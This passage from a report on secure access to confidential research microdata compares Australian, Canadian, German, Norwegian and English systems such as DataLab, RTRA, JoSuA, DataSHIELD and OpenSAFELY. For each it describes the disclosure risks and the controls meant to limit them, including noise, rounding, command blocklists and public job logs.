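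The last term is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Designers of a menu system open to a broad public have to assume that somebody will try, so they focus on making attempts fail. SURE's managers instead used ethics committees, training, contracts and penalties to make attempts rare. Suppose one researcher in 1,000 would try to identify someone and half of the attempts would succeed. The risk per researcher is then one in 2,000. If every researcher tried, the software would have to defeat 1,999 of every 2,000 attempts to keep the risk that low.

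Trewin, who wrote up the Melbourne workshop, argued that data holders had damaged their data by concentrating on the last term. Trewin thought that most researchers want to behave well and that offices should start by trusting them. In *Evidence-based, context-sensitive, user-centred, risk-managed SDC planning*, Hafner, Lenz and colleagues (2015) similarly criticised disclosure control for relying on theoretical models and worst cases. Chien, an ABS methodologist, cites a 2017 study by Green and colleagues that found researchers were more likely to act appropriately when offices treated them as trustworthy.

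Seeing the records also improves the research. Suppose a researcher links tax and hospital records and finds that 3% of people have two different years of birth. On a remote desktop, she can open 50 of these cases and may notice within minutes that one hospital entered the year of admission as the year of birth. With submitted jobs, she has to think of that explanation before she can write a program to test it. A test file won't help, because its makers didn't know about the mistake either.

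A command filter hinders careful users and does little to help them. LISSY blocks frequency tables of income because they list the records, but a researcher may have a good reason to look at such a table without wanting to publish it. On a remote desktop she can view the table, and staff check only the output she wants to take away.

That saves work for staff too, because she can throw away her failed attempts before anyone checks them.

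### What trust leaves uncovered

The formula covers only deliberate attempts, but Trewin's report considered accidental breaches more likely. An honest researcher can publish a table in which one cell describes a single person, and neither ethics review nor the threat of prison will prevent this mistake. The expected number of disclosures also rises with the number of users. If the risk is one in 2,000 per researcher, a service with 4,000 researchers should expect two disclosures.

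A remote desktop keeps the file on the data holder's computer but shows its contents on a screen that someone can photograph. A user who photographs 40 new rows every five seconds can copy 28,800 rows in an hour, and software can turn the pictures into text. RADL's users, by comparison, could download 30 records. The data holder can't detect the photography from its logs, so it depends almost entirely on the user's honesty.

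The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *DataLab Access* (2022) lists DataLab's technical controls: sealed-off virtual computers, login checks that use more than a password, separation between projects, constant monitoring and restrictions on where users can log in from. These keep strangers out and stop an approved user from simply sending the file to somebody else, but they cannot detect a colleague looking over the user's shoulder.

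That is one reason the user's location matters more for a desktop than for submitted jobs. Denmark did not let foreign institutes use its system remotely, and Australian penalties are harder to enforce abroad. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) eventually ran a pilot for users outside the country. Under its *Access outside of Australia* (October 2025), security staff and the organisations that supplied the data review each application, and the Australian Statistician makes the final decision.

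The Australian Bureau of Statistics also commissioned a review of these plans from Felix Ritchie, an economist who helped devise the Five Safes. Ritchie concluded in November 2025 that the pilot had revealed few new risks and that the plans had no significant flaws. Ritchie was sympathetic to the approach, based the review on two documents and some meetings, and did not try to break into the system. But the pilot had put foreign users on the system, so the assessment was not purely theoretical.

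Ritchie found a gap in the rules on screen sharing. Researchers in different cities want to look at results together, and an ordinary video call could show the records to people not approved to see them. Ritchie recommended a policy that would allow and regulate standard meeting tools. The ABS instead built LabLink, a video tool that runs inside DataLab and was in trial by mid-2026.

### Few recorded breaches, and few ways to detect them

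There is little sign of harm under either model. Rowland reported that Denmark's first two years had produced no breaches of confidentiality. Thygesen wrote more cautiously that "no severe violation of the rules" had taken place, which leaves room for minor violations, and staff had a procedure for printouts that contained too much detail. For Australia, O'Keefe and colleagues cited a 2010 study as support for saying there was "little or no evidence" of privacy complaints or breaches in research, but that study predates both SURE and DataLab. The ABS's and O'Keefe's accounts of RADL mention no breaches or suspended users.

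These records can't show which model is safer, because few people used the early systems and each office mostly judged its own. Some breaches would also be harder to detect on a remote desktop. RADL kept every program and result, so an investigator could have reconstructed years later what a user had received, but a desktop's logs would not show that someone had copied figures from the screen by hand. The absence of known breaches is therefore weaker evidence that desktops are safe than it would be for remote execution, though it does count against the idea that researchers are constantly trying to identify people.

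One of the firmer recommendations in Ritchie's review was that the ABS should refer to evidence when it rates risks, which suggests that some of the bureau's ratings had relied on judgement alone.

### Approvals before, checks after

Approving researchers as trusted users takes administrative work. At the Melbourne workshop, the Productivity Commission, a government research body, described waiting almost half a year for approval to study housing assistance, a subject nobody considered controversial. Another project involved nine data collections in four jurisdictions and needed the agreement of five ethics committees. Unlike RADL's users, who waited for each job, these researchers waited months before they could start writing code.

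Most PLIDA approvals now last for the life of a project, and the ABS is introducing a standard procedure to replace its separate arrangements with each university. The new procedure still requires a report and a review of access every six months. DataLab's fees rose by 10% in July 2025 because security, cloud computing and staff cost more.

ABS staff check everything that a researcher takes out of DataLab, and this work has proved harder to reduce. Alves and Ritchie point out in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* that secure research facilities depend on people for these checks. Fixed rules are quick to apply but block some harmless results and pass some risky ones. Statisticians often prefer a principles-based check, which considers each result in context, because it is safer and lets more harmless results through, but it needs a checker who understands the analysis.

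Complementary disclosure remains a problem on desktops too, since no checker can remember every table that other projects have released. After a 2024 survey of DataLab's users, the Australian Bureau of Statistics gave them a single place to submit and track clearance requests (*DataLab and Data Integration User Experience Survey*), but someone still has to read the output.

By 2022, Chien and colleagues at the ABS were planning tools to let trusted researchers protect their own results. The ABS now has an R prototype called FAST (Fortified, Assured, Streamlined, Trusted), which brings TableBuilder's method into DataLab. A researcher runs the final table through FAST, which adds noise to each cell based on the keys of the people in it. FAST derives the keys from the identifiers behind the records, so the same people get the same keys in every project. If two teams publish a count of the same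 group, the counts match, so comparing them reveals nothing more.

FAST's designers also wanted to measure the protection, so they used differential privacy. Its usual definition compares the data with and without one person. The probability of any set of results in one case may be at most e^ε times its probability in the other, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give more protection.

The allowance matters because FAST's noise has fixed limits. Suppose a group has either 19 or 20 members, depending on whether one doctor belongs to it, and the noise never exceeds 2. A published count of 22 is possible only if the doctor belongs, so it reveals the doctor's membership with certainty. δ must be at least as large as the probability of such a count, so the designers try to keep that probability low.

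Noise for small counts has to be asymmetric. The software can add 2 to a count of 1 but can't subtract 2, because the result would be negative, and the noise must still average zero. It could subtract 1 with a probability of 40%, change nothing with 30%, add 1 with 20% and add 2 with 10%. A true zero has to stay zero, because noise could only increase it and so wouldn't average zero. A published count above zero therefore means that the group has at least one member.

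A second program checks the output before release, using a digital signature to confirm that the table came from FAST, so staff do not need to examine every cell. Researchers can run any command while they work, but to avoid waiting for manual review, they have to produce their final tables with an approved tool.

So far FAST handles only counts. Its designers have left totals, such as a firm's sales, and regression results for later, though regressions are a large part of what people use DataLab for. Germany's Institute for Employment Research had kept job submission and used JoSuA to reduce manual review by separating results that researchers only wanted to look at from those they meant to publish.

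## Canada and Germany automate the checks, 2009 to 2026

Statistics Canada and Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) each had a service in which staff checked every result before a researcher received it. Neither service could grow much without more staff to do the checking. In the 2010s both offices automated most of it. Statistics Canada allowed so few kinds of calculation that software could apply fixed rules to all the results. IAB still let researchers write their own Stata programs, and its staff checked only the results that someone wanted to present or publish.

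### Seven procedures

By 2011 Statistics Canada had more than 24 research data centres at universities, but many researchers disliked having to submit proposals, travel to a centre and work within its limited opening hours, as Simard reported in *Real Time Remote Access at Statistics Canada* (2011). The agency wanted a service researchers could use from their own desks at any hour. Its prototype resembled ANDRE, the American health statistics system, according to Statistics Canada's summary of the privacy assessment, *Real Time Remote Access Application for Household Cross Sectional Surveys*.

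The Real Time Remote Access (RTRA) pilot opened in spring 2010 with seven social surveys and produced only tables of totals. Federal departments paid for much of the development and supplied the first users. To save money, the developers reused existing systems wherever they could.

A researcher sends RTRA a SAS program in two parts. The first part prepares the data, and the second calls a procedure that Statistics Canada wrote. This program, with made-up file and variable names, counts adults by education and sex:

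```
data work.adults;
  set RTRAData.survey2015;
  if age < 18 then delete;
run;
%RTRAFreq(
  InputDataset=work.adults,
  OutputName=Table1,
  ClassVarList=Education Sex,
  UserWeight=Finalwt);
```

The second part can use seven basic procedures, which University of Toronto Libraries describe in a guide for their users. Some of the names sound alike, so the table gives an invented example of each:

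| Procedure | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Estimated number of people | Smokers in each province |
| Percent distribution | Each cell's share of the whole table | Percentage of Canadians who are smokers living in Manitoba |
| Proportion | Share within one group | Percentage of Manitobans who smoke |
| Mean | Average | Average income of nurses |
| Percentile | Value below which a given share of people fall | Income that a quarter of nurses earn less than |
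| Ratio | One total divided by another | All rent paid divided by all income |
| Share | One group's part of a total | Percentage of all income that goes to people over 65 |

Variants of these procedures can also calculate changes between groups or over time. Regressions, correlations and graphs are missing.

Statistics Canada uses an allowlist for procedures but a blocklist for the first part of the program, which is ordinary SAS code. *System limitations* lists more than 50 forbidden words. They include PUT, which would write a record's values to the run's log, and `_N_`, which numbers the rows as SAS reads them, so a program could use it to keep only the 57th person. SYSTASK starts other software, FTP transfers files, and PEEK reads the computer's memory. RTRA also rejects certain uses of % and &, the symbols that SAS macros need, presumably for the same reason ANDRE banned macros. ANDRE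 also banned PRINT, but it isn't on Statistics Canada's list, presumably because RTRA runs only its own output procedures.

SAS logs normally report how many records remain after each step. A user could filter the data to 43-year-old dentists in Prince Edward Island and read their number from the log without requesting a table. RTRA therefore replaces every such count with xxxxxx.

Users still decide what goes into a permitted procedure. A user could create a variable that equals income for one respondent and zero for everyone else, then multiply its average by the number of people to get that respondent's income. Statistics Canada's *Basic Mean for RTRA* blocks this by requiring a variable to have at least four different values, but the user could meet that rule by giving two other people values of one and two dollars. The survey weights offer better protection, because RTRA multiplies each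 person's value by a weight that users can't see, so the user would recover the income times an unknown number.

### Rounding that adds up

RTRA rounds its results and returns only weighted figures. According to Statistics Canada's user guide, it requires a minimum number of cases only for means, so a cell in a table of counts may rest on a single respondent. However, Price (2014) listed suppression of small cells among the controls in *Real Time Remote Access (RTRA)*, a set of slides from the agency, so the rule may have changed or may have applied only to means.

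Ordinary rounding produces tables that don't add up. If three regions have 34 people each, the total is 102. Rounded to the nearest ten, each region becomes 30 and the total becomes 100. Controlled rounding raises one of the regions to 40 so that they add up to 100. In a larger table, raising one cell also changes the sum of its column, so the software has to adjust another cell, and so on.

The work grows quickly with the number of variables. A table of three variables with three categories each becomes a block of 4 × 4 × 4 cells once totals are added. It has 16 lines of cells in each of three directions, so 48 sums must be correct. Simard gives an example of a table with 3,921 sums, whose five variables have 6, 8, 4, 2 and 3 categories. In some tests, a million rounds of adjustment took about three hours, and more rounds did not always improve the table. The team gave large tables fewer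 rounds so that ten tables would take about 90 minutes, and accepted that the largest ones might not add up perfectly.

For dollar amounts, the pilot rounded larger figures more coarsely: 12,345 became 12,300, and 1,234,567 became 1,235,000.

Each survey has its own rounding base. In the longer examples in Statistics Canada's *Basic Frequency for RTRA*, which use the Labour Force Survey, every count is a multiple of 250, so that survey's base is probably 250. Rounding makes it harder, but not impossible, to expose someone by subtracting one table from another, the attack that helped end the US Census Bureau's plan for open tabulation. Suppose a group has an estimated 12,360 members, and a user repeats the count without one respondent, who stands for 180 people. The estimate falls to 12,180, but both figures round to 12,250. If the group had started at 12,400, the published count would have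 dropped from 12,500 to 12,250, and the user would know that someone had left.

### What Canada got for the short list

Canadian law lets few people other than Statistics Canada's employees see confidential records. Researchers who use a research data centre must therefore become "deemed employees", which takes time. RTRA's users never see a record, so they can skip this step. Price reported that a new account took about a week and gave access to any of the 27 data collections then available, without approval for each project.

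Researchers must still describe their objectives briefly when they apply, and Statistics Canada periodically checks that their programs match. This is much less work than writing a research proposal. An economist can check whether a survey has enough young widows for a study before writing a proposal.

Results come back quickly because nobody reads them before release. Users of the pilot waited 30 minutes on average, although the system could take three hours in addition to the program's running time. According to the Toronto guide, users can now expect to wait a few minutes. Statistics Canada also supplies test files and a copy of the procedures, so users can try a whole program on their own computers before submitting it.

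Each user may make ten successful submissions a day, with up to ten procedures in each, for a maximum of 100 tables a day. Failed programs don't count toward the limit. The cap is generous for ordinary research but does little to stop an intruder, who could collect 36,500 tables in a year. Simard rated RTRA's disclosure risk above that of a research data centre because the automatic checks might fail and users could combine the results of many jobs.

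Statistics Canada kept all output from the prototype so that staff could audit it. Under the terms in its *Governance*, the agency can also revoke a user's access indefinitely and may do the same to the organisation that sponsored the user, so an organisation that pays for a subscription has some reason to monitor who uses it.

### Two universities subscribe

Federal departments had about 50 RTRA accounts in 2011–12. Universities were much less interested. In 2016 a group of librarians, with one member from Statistics Canada, surveyed the 80 institutions in the agency's data programme for colleges and universities. *Statistics Canada's Real-Time Remote Access (RTRA) Service* (Stephenson, Leahey and colleagues, 2017) reports that 42 replied. Of the 39 that answered the question about subscribing at the current price, 38 were not interested. Only the universities of Ottawa and Toronto had subscriptions.

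RTRA cost $5,000 a year for two users at a time, or $10,000 for any number. Many libraries were cutting their budgets, and some expected only two or three researchers a year to use the service. The other obstacle was that programs had to be written in SAS. At 33 of the 39 institutions surveyed, the library contact knew of nobody in-house who could help a researcher write one. Most respondents wanted a graphical interface, so Australia's TableBuilder, which had let users create tables from menus since 2009, would have suited them better. About 40% of respondents also had a research data centre on their own campus.

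Trials at two universities give a better idea than a survey of librarians can of how many researchers would have used RTRA if it had been free and easy. Guelph's library helped researchers through each step in 2013–14 and concluded that it could not keep up the hours this took. At Ottawa, the Faculty of Social Science funded a graduate student to work quarter-time with the library, teaching people to write their own programs. The university went from two accounts in autumn 2014 to ten by January 2015, with users from fields including law, nursing and engineering. Descriptive statistics alone met most of their needs. The seven procedures therefore seem to have been enough for many of the people who used them, but those people needed a good deal of teaching first.

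The service has grown less than its designers planned. In 2011 they hoped to offer statistical modelling within three to five years. Simard saw two ways to protect the results. Statistics Canada could write a separate rule for every statistic in every package, such as the median in SAS and the proportion in SPSS, which would be laborious. It could instead alter the risky records once, before any analysis, and let users run many kinds of analysis without further checks.

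The usual rules for regression required at least ten degrees of freedom (roughly, ten more cases than coefficients) and at least one explanatory variable that was not just a set of categories. They also required the office to withhold one coefficient, such as the constant. In the invented valley with one large family, the constant and the family's coefficient add up to its income. But the constant in that model is the average income of people living alone, so a user could get it from an ordinary table and still work out the family's income.

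In August 2026 the service's home page, Statistics Canada's *Real Time Remote Access*, still listed the same seven kinds of statistics and no regression. By then Canadian researchers could run regressions from their desks by other means. *Modernizing Access to Statistics Canada's Microdata Files*, a conference abstract, describes two cloud services the agency launched in 2021 and 2022. The Virtual DataLab lets accredited users analyse de-identified records with a choice of software, but the most sensitive data remain on the agency's premises. The second service offers tables and linear regressions on public-use files.

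### JoSuA's two modes

IAB's records reveal a lot about individuals because they cover workers' jobs, unemployment and training schemes day by day from 1975 onwards, and some files link workers to their employers. Until 2015, researchers emailed their programs to IAB's research data centre (FDZ in German). Staff copied each program by hand into an isolated network, then retrieved the results by hand and checked them. The centre received about 1,800 job submissions in 2014, and the number was rising.

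In April 2015 FDZ switched to JoSuA (Job Submission Application), software from the Institute for the Study of Labor (IZA) in Bonn. The project ran from June 2008 to the end of 2014, according to FDZ's *Remote data access with JoSuA*. Researchers now upload a program through a web page, and JoSuA passes it to computers inside the isolated network.

A faster route into the network would not by itself have saved staff from reading the output. But researchers publish only a small part of their output, as Eberle, Müller and Heining explained in *A Modern Job Submission Application* (2016). They use the rest to check that they have prepared the data properly or to compare models. JoSuA therefore asks researchers to choose between two modes for each job:

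| | "Internal Use" | "Presentation / Publication" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preparing data, trying out models | Results for a talk, article or book |
| Check | Automatic script | Scientific staff |
| Form of results | Images in the web page, no download | Text files to download |
| Wait after the run | Almost none | Until staff have finished |

With JoSuA, a researcher can try eleven models in "Internal Use" and then resubmit for publication only the one that works. This saves FDZ staff much of the work that a remote desktop would save, without showing anyone a row of data.

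LISSY's staff read output only if a filter flags it, whereas FDZ's staff read everything that researchers can download. A failure of the script therefore affects only results that are supposed to stay inside JoSuA.

### The hours saved

By May 2016 about 200 projects were using JoSuA and sending around 700 jobs a month, 85% of them for internal use. A manual review took 16 minutes on average in 2015, though individual reviews ranged from one minute to three hours. These figures are enough to estimate how much work the two modes saved:

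| | 2014, by email | 2016, two modes | 2016, if staff read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs a month | 150 | 700 | 700 |
| Jobs that staff review | 150 | 105 | 700 |
| Review hours a month | 40 | 28 | 187 |
| Review hours a quarter | 120 | 84 | 560 |

The estimates agree well with the hours that FDZ staff recorded for reviews, which fell from about 120 in the first quarter of 2015 to 90 in the first quarter of 2016, while the number of jobs more than quadrupled. Reading everything would have taken 187 hours a month, more than one full-time job.

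The 187 hours probably overstate the saving, because researchers would not have sent 700 jobs a month if they had to wait for a person to read each one. When results come back at once, researchers can send a short program, look at the result and send another, instead of putting as much as possible into one program and waiting for days, so some of the growth must be the same research split into smaller jobs. But the fall from 120 hours to 90 is a recorded saving, and it happened while researchers were getting most of their results sooner.

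### What the script misses

The "Internal Use" script searches the output with regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text. It could, for instance, find every line of a table that ends in a number below some minimum and blank it out. This works only if the output includes the number of cases. According to its instructions for JoSuA, FDZ requires users to follow its programming guidelines and asks them to start from its Stata templates. A standard layout presumably helps both the script and the staff.

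But a script that matches patterns can't detect that two averages from different jobs cover groups that differ by one doctor, or that a constant and a coefficient add up to one family's income. Eberle and colleagues acknowledged that such scripts are never "all-encompassing". At the 2016 rate, researchers saw the results of about 595 jobs a month without anyone having read them first.

FDZ covers this gap with a data use agreement, which each research institution signs. The agreement forbids researchers to take screenshots or photographs of internal results, or to show those results to anyone outside the project. The results have a watermark behind them as a reminder. Researchers may use internal results only to prepare their analyses. Once they submit a job for publication, JoSuA closes access to the results of their earlier internal jobs.

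Converting text to images prevents copying and pasting, but users can still photograph the screen. Unlike a remote desktop, though, JoSuA shows only tables and coefficients that have already been filtered. The contract therefore has less to protect against, if the filter removes anything that looks like a list of records.

### JoSuA in 2026

FDZ also includes job submission through JoSuA in every contract for visits to its secure rooms and for its remote desktop, according to IAB's current manual. Visitors upload programs they have written at home, and FDZ reviews them before visitors can open them inside the secure network. Undated FDZ slides list only two datasets for the remote desktop, a sample of employment histories and a panel of establishments. FDZ charges no fees.

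Researchers can now submit up to nine internal jobs a day for each project directory. That is close to Canada's limit of ten, although a JoSuA job can contain analyses that RTRA doesn't offer. The 2016 average was 3.5 jobs per project per month, so the limit would affect few projects outside their busiest days. FDZ now publishes monthly counts of jobs in each mode, starting with July 2025, on its "FDZ in numbers" pages.

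Other German data centres have adopted JoSuA, including those of the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training and the Institute for Educational Quality Improvement. In January 2026 the University of Bonn began to take over responsibility for the software, and two specialists joined the university's staff to develop and run it (University of Bonn, 2026).

### Morpheus allows every command

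Four years before FDZ introduced JoSuA, the German state statistical office for Berlin and Brandenburg tried to avoid both limiting researchers to a short list of statistics and filtering their output. Its staff ran researchers' programs by hand, and results took several days. A remote desktop looked legally doubtful, because legal opinions presented to a German working group in 2010 held that showing records on a distant screen counted as transmitting them. In *Morpheus* (2011), Höninger proposed showing researchers altered records instead and letting them run any command.

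Morpheus keeps the original and an anonymised version of each file on the office's server. The office makes the anonymised version by changing values, for example by adding random noise or swapping values between records. Researchers can browse this version and use all of Stata on it. Morpheus also runs each command on the original file but doesn't show researchers the results. Under each number from the anonymised file, it prints a measure of how far that number may be from the true one.

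In Höninger's example, 48,305 firms exported an average of 14.71% of their sales, according to the anonymised file. The line below gave a distance of 0.06 percentage points, so the true average lay between 14.65% and 14.77%, which is close enough for a researcher to use safely. If incomes appeared to rise by 10% but the distance was 20 percentage points, the result would be useless, and the researcher would have to ask for a run on the original data.

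Morpheus doesn't print the exact distance, because a user could add it to the result or subtract it and get two candidates for the true value. Höninger first considered multiplying the distance by a random number that averaged one, but half the time this would have made the anonymised result look more accurate than it was. The revised method multiplies the distance by a random number between one and a secret limit, so the printed distance is never too small. As under the Drop q Rule, repeating an analysis on the same records produces the same random number.

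This protects large groups better than small ones. For example, the only large family in the valley has an income of €93,250, and the anonymised file might show €91,000. The true distance is €2,250, and a random factor of 1.2 turns it into €2,700. The user then knows for certain that the family's income is between €88,300 and €93,700, which many people would regard as a disclosure. The less the office changes the records, the narrower this range becomes. If the office leaves a value unchanged, the distance is zero, and multiplying it by a random factor still gives zero. Höninger had noticed the problem with zeros but did not solve it.

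Each dataset would also have needed its own anonymised version that kept every record and category, so that each command would work on both files. The office could not have merged small groups as it might for a public-use file.

Staff would still have checked the final results, which came from the original data, before publication. JoSuA later also separated working results from published ones, but without a second version of every file. Höninger had a working prototype for Stata in 2011 but still needed software to handle logins and jobs. Morpheus does not appear to have entered regular service.

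## Newer systems built around submitted code, 2010 to 2026

Medical researchers returned to submitted code because their records sat in several places, and laws or promises to patients often stopped anyone from combining them. Statistical offices seldom had this problem. A study of very premature babies, for example, may need children from several countries, since no single hospital sees enough of them. A remote desktop is little help because it shows the researcher only one organisation's records.

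DataSHIELD and OpenSAFELY both send code to wherever the records are. Norway's microdata.no keeps its data in one place, but its users never see individual records either.

### DataSHIELD's paired functions

The DataSHIELD project started in 2009. *DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each hospital or institute keeps its records on its own server and the researcher works from a computer elsewhere. Both ends run R, but the researcher cannot send ordinary R commands to the servers. Each operation needs a function on the researcher's computer to send a request and a matching function on the server to carry it out. For example, `ds.table` has each server count its patients by category and return the table.

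Before running a request, the DataSHIELD server checks it with a parser, which rejects calls to any function that the data holder has not permitted and any text with characters that could carry hidden code. DataSHIELD thus uses an allowlist, whereas LISSY uses a blocklist. DataSHIELD's allowlist is also stricter than the one in Statistics Canada's Real Time Remote Access, which covers only output procedures. In DataSHIELD, even turning a column of text into numbers requires an approved function.

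Some server functions, called assign functions, create objects such as new variables on the server and report only whether they succeeded. The others, called aggregate functions, return summary results. This division lets a data holder tell which functions release results. The server has no equivalent of R's `print`, and its regression functions do not return residuals or predicted values. The developers also check that error messages do not reveal data, a problem in ANDRE, where staff had to remove data from SAS logs.

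### One regression, round by round

Suppose two hospitals want to know how much smoking raises the odds of heart disease. A logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates two numbers, a baseline and the effect of smoking. The software starts from a guess and adjusts both until they fit the patient data as well as possible.

DataSHIELD splits model fitting between the analyst's computer and the servers that hold the data. *Data harmonization and federated analysis of population-based studies* explains that each server returns a score vector and an information matrix after every round. The score vector shows which way each estimate should move to fit that server's data better, and the information matrix helps determine how far.

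If both estimates start at zero, the model gives every patient a 50% chance of heart disease. Hospital A has 400 patients, 90 of them with the disease. The model predicts 200, so the first number in the score vector is 90 − 200 = −110. Of its 100 smokers, 30 have the disease and the model predicts 50, so the second number is −20. In this round each patient adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the information. Here is everything the two hospitals send (the figures are invented):

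| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, baseline | −110 | −150 | −260 |
| Score, smoking | −20 | −30 | −50 |
| Information, baseline | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Information, smoking | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Information, baseline with smoking | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The researcher's computer adds the columns and solves two equations for the baseline *a* and the smoking effect *b*:

250*a* + 75*b* = −260
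75*a* + 75*b* = −50

The solution is *a* = −1.2 and *b* = 0.53. The computer sends these values to the hospitals, which recalculate their figures. The estimate for smoking is 0.68 after the second round and 0.69 after the third, and then hardly changes. Since e^0.69 is about 2, smoking doubles the odds. The hospitals would have found the same by pooling their records.

Such summaries can sometimes expose individuals, so *Data harmonization and federated analysis of population-based studies* goes too far in describing them as data that "cannot possibly lead to the identification" of anyone. Hospital A's five numbers are equivalent to a small table: 400 patients, 100 smokers, 90 people with the disease, 30 of them smokers. The table is harmless here, but if there were only one smoker, it would show whether that person had the disease. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for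 Linear Mixed Models* (2026) notes more generally that summaries good enough for an exact regression can still expose individuals when a site has few patients, particularly if the variables take only a few values.

### Thresholds and logs at each site

By default, DataSHIELD's server functions therefore block any table with a non-empty cell of fewer than three people, and any subset of fewer than three. A regression may have at most about one coefficient for every three patients. In scatter plots, DataSHIELD either moves each point to the average position of several neighbouring points or adds random noise.

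Each data holder sets its own limits, which researchers can see but cannot change. Avraam and colleagues consider 5 or 10 a reasonable minimum count for a cell. Because a study of a rare disease may consist almost entirely of small counts, they also allow for a minimum of 1, which amounts to no check.

Minimum sizes do little to prevent complementary disclosure. To reduce that risk, a data holder can switch off whole groups of functions, using settings with names such as "avocado" and "banana". The strictest setting removes most of the tools for selecting and combining subsets, so it also rules out much ordinary research.

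DataSHIELD logs every command, and only the data holder can read the log. Avraam and colleagues point out that the log can't be used to detect a one-step disclosure, because the command would look like a valid analysis. Developers have to repair the function that allows it. A disclosure that takes several steps leaves a sequence of commands that software might recognise, but in 2025 the developers were still working on a monitor that could block such attempts as they happened. They also recommend that a person check results before publication, but the researcher has already seen the results by then.

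### Norway writes its own language

Norwegian researchers could already apply for copies of register data, but the procedure was slow and laborious. In 2012 the Norwegian Research Council funded a project of about €4 million to replace much of it. One condition was that users would never see the records. Heldal, Johansen and Risnes report in *Instant Access to Microdata* that researchers were sceptical at first. The service, microdata.no, opened in March 2018 with 124 variables on 10 million units.

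Users of microdata.no log in through a browser and write scripts in a language made for the platform. *Output SDC Measures and User Behaviour Detection in microdata.no* (Klungre, 2025) lists commands for choosing variables, filtering people, creating or changing variables, and producing summaries, tables and regressions. A user might choose income and education, keep only people in their thirties, and ask for average income at each level of education. Software checks and alters each result before showing it, without staff involvement, so the user can look at the answer and type the next command.

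Because the designers wrote the language themselves, they did not have to search it for dangerous commands, as LISSY's staff must do with each release of Stata. They still had to protect the results, and in 2018 built in three measures to do so.

The designers required every analysis to cover at least 1,000 people. They also added noise of up to 5 to every count, and similar noise to other totals. The noise stays the same when a request for the same population is repeated, an idea the designers took from Australia's TableBuilder. The noise distorts small counts more, since an error of 5 is 0.5% of a count of 1,000 but 25% of a count of 20.

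The third measure was winsorization, in which the software lowers the top 1% of values to the value where that 1% begins and raises the bottom 1% in the same way. Suppose one of a town's 1,000 earners makes 100 million kroner a year and the other 999 average 500,000. The true mean is 599,500, so anyone who knows the town can estimate its richest resident's income. If the top 1% begins at 1.5 million, that resident counts as earning 1.5 million, and the mean falls to about 501,000 (ignoring the small changes to other people's incomes). The software repeats the calculation each time a user selects a smaller group, so an unusual person cannot stand out in that group either.

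This method makes averages wrong wherever a few people have much of the money. Heldal and colleagues still preferred it to the noise that differential privacy requires, which they thought would damage the results more. By 2025, Klungre's list of measures also included suppressing small groups and making output less precise.

### Nine hundred users and no applications

To use microdata.no, an institution signs one contract. Its staff and students can then analyse every variable without describing a project to anyone. Risnes (2023), the product manager, promised access "from day 1 (no paperwork)" to 405 variables. The legal reasoning, given by Schnelle, Gløersen and Sjøberg in *Microdata.no*, is that users never process personal data because they receive only anonymised results.

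Thirteen institutions signed up within about three months of the launch. Schnelle and colleagues later counted nearly 80 institutions, more than 700 employees and 200 students using the platform, and more than 700 variables. They also recorded about 500 publications and more than 80 master's theses citing it. LISSY, which required a research proposal, averaged 213 users a year in the early 2000s.

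Researchers who need the records themselves still apply for them. Statistics Norway's *When to apply for microdata* suggests that they define their population and variables in microdata.no and attach the script to their application.

Health data may be added next. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health has been testing a version in which it would load its own registers, decide when to publish them, and withdraw them if necessary. Users could link these registers to Statistics Norway's data under the same output rules.

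### OpenSAFELY and the dummy patients

Earlier plans to copy England's GP records into a central database led 3 million people to opt out, according to the Bennett Institute's *The past, present and future of OpenSAFELY* (2024). In spring 2020 the institute, part of the University of Oxford, needed those records to find out who was dying of COVID-19. It built OpenSAFELY in 42 days with the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, NHS England and TPP, a company that stores records for GPs. The records stayed in TPP's data centre. The first paper, released on 7 May 2020, covered 17 million adults.

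Researchers first define the patients and variables they want in a query language called ehrQL. OpenSAFELY then generates dummy data with columns for those variables. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, stress that the dummy data are random and not derived from real patients' records, unlike synthetic data, which could reveal information about those patients.

The researcher writes the rest of the analysis in R, Python or Stata, tests it on the dummy data, and uploads everything to GitHub, a website for sharing code. OpenSAFELY then runs the code where the records are stored. When the service also covered EMIS, the other main supplier of GP record systems, the same query ran in both companies' databases and the researcher combined the results.

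OpenSAFELY does not restrict analysis code to a list of permitted methods. Its main restriction comes earlier, because ehrQL produces only one row per patient. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) gives the example of a patient who receives atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, on 12 January, 19 June and 22 August. The researcher's dataset shows the first date, the last date and a count of three, but not the gaps of 158 and 64 days between prescriptions. A researcher who wants to study gaps in treatment has to define a variable for them beforehand.

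### The public log

In late 2020, the Bennett Institute put a list of all jobs on the web, partly because privacy campaigners had asked for it. *OpenSAFELY's Logs* list each request's project, user and start time, the data centre that ran it and how many of its jobs finished. By June 2026 the request numbers had passed 26,300, and one request can contain hundreds of jobs.

Of the 25 requests in OpenSAFELY's *Event log* from 4 to 12 September 2025, 11 had failed. One from the University of Bristol stopped after finishing one of its 904 jobs, and three days later a new request in the same workspace had finished 836 of 896. The log doesn't give reasons, but some failures probably came from values in the real patient data that the randomly generated dummy data lacked.

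LISSY, JoSuA and DataSHIELD keep logs too, but only the data holder can read them. Publishing the code is safe in OpenSAFELY because researchers develop it on dummy data, outside the secure environment, and never see a patient's record. Code written on a remote desktop may contain a patient's details in a comment or a filter, so someone must read it before it is released.

The log deters misuse because a researcher who looked up a politician's illness would have to do it under their own name, in code that strangers could later read. It does not block jobs, and a member of the public who spots a suspicious one will usually be too late to stop it. The code can also stay private while a study is in progress, until the researchers share results or until 12 months after the code first ran on real data, so OpenSAFELY's (2026) statement that "every line of code that runs is public" is true only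 after a delay.

The log also makes it harder to run many analyses and report only the one that worked. Nab and colleagues found that all 59 completed papers from the platform had shared their code by January 2024, compared with under 0.5% of medical research overall. Sharing the code also lets other researchers check an analysis or reuse parts of it.

In 2021, citizens' juries compared several uses of health data during the pandemic, and 77% of jurors were very much in support of OpenSAFELY, the highest share for any of the uses compared. The record does not show how much the log contributed to public trust, since OpenSAFELY had many other protections.

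### Two people check each release

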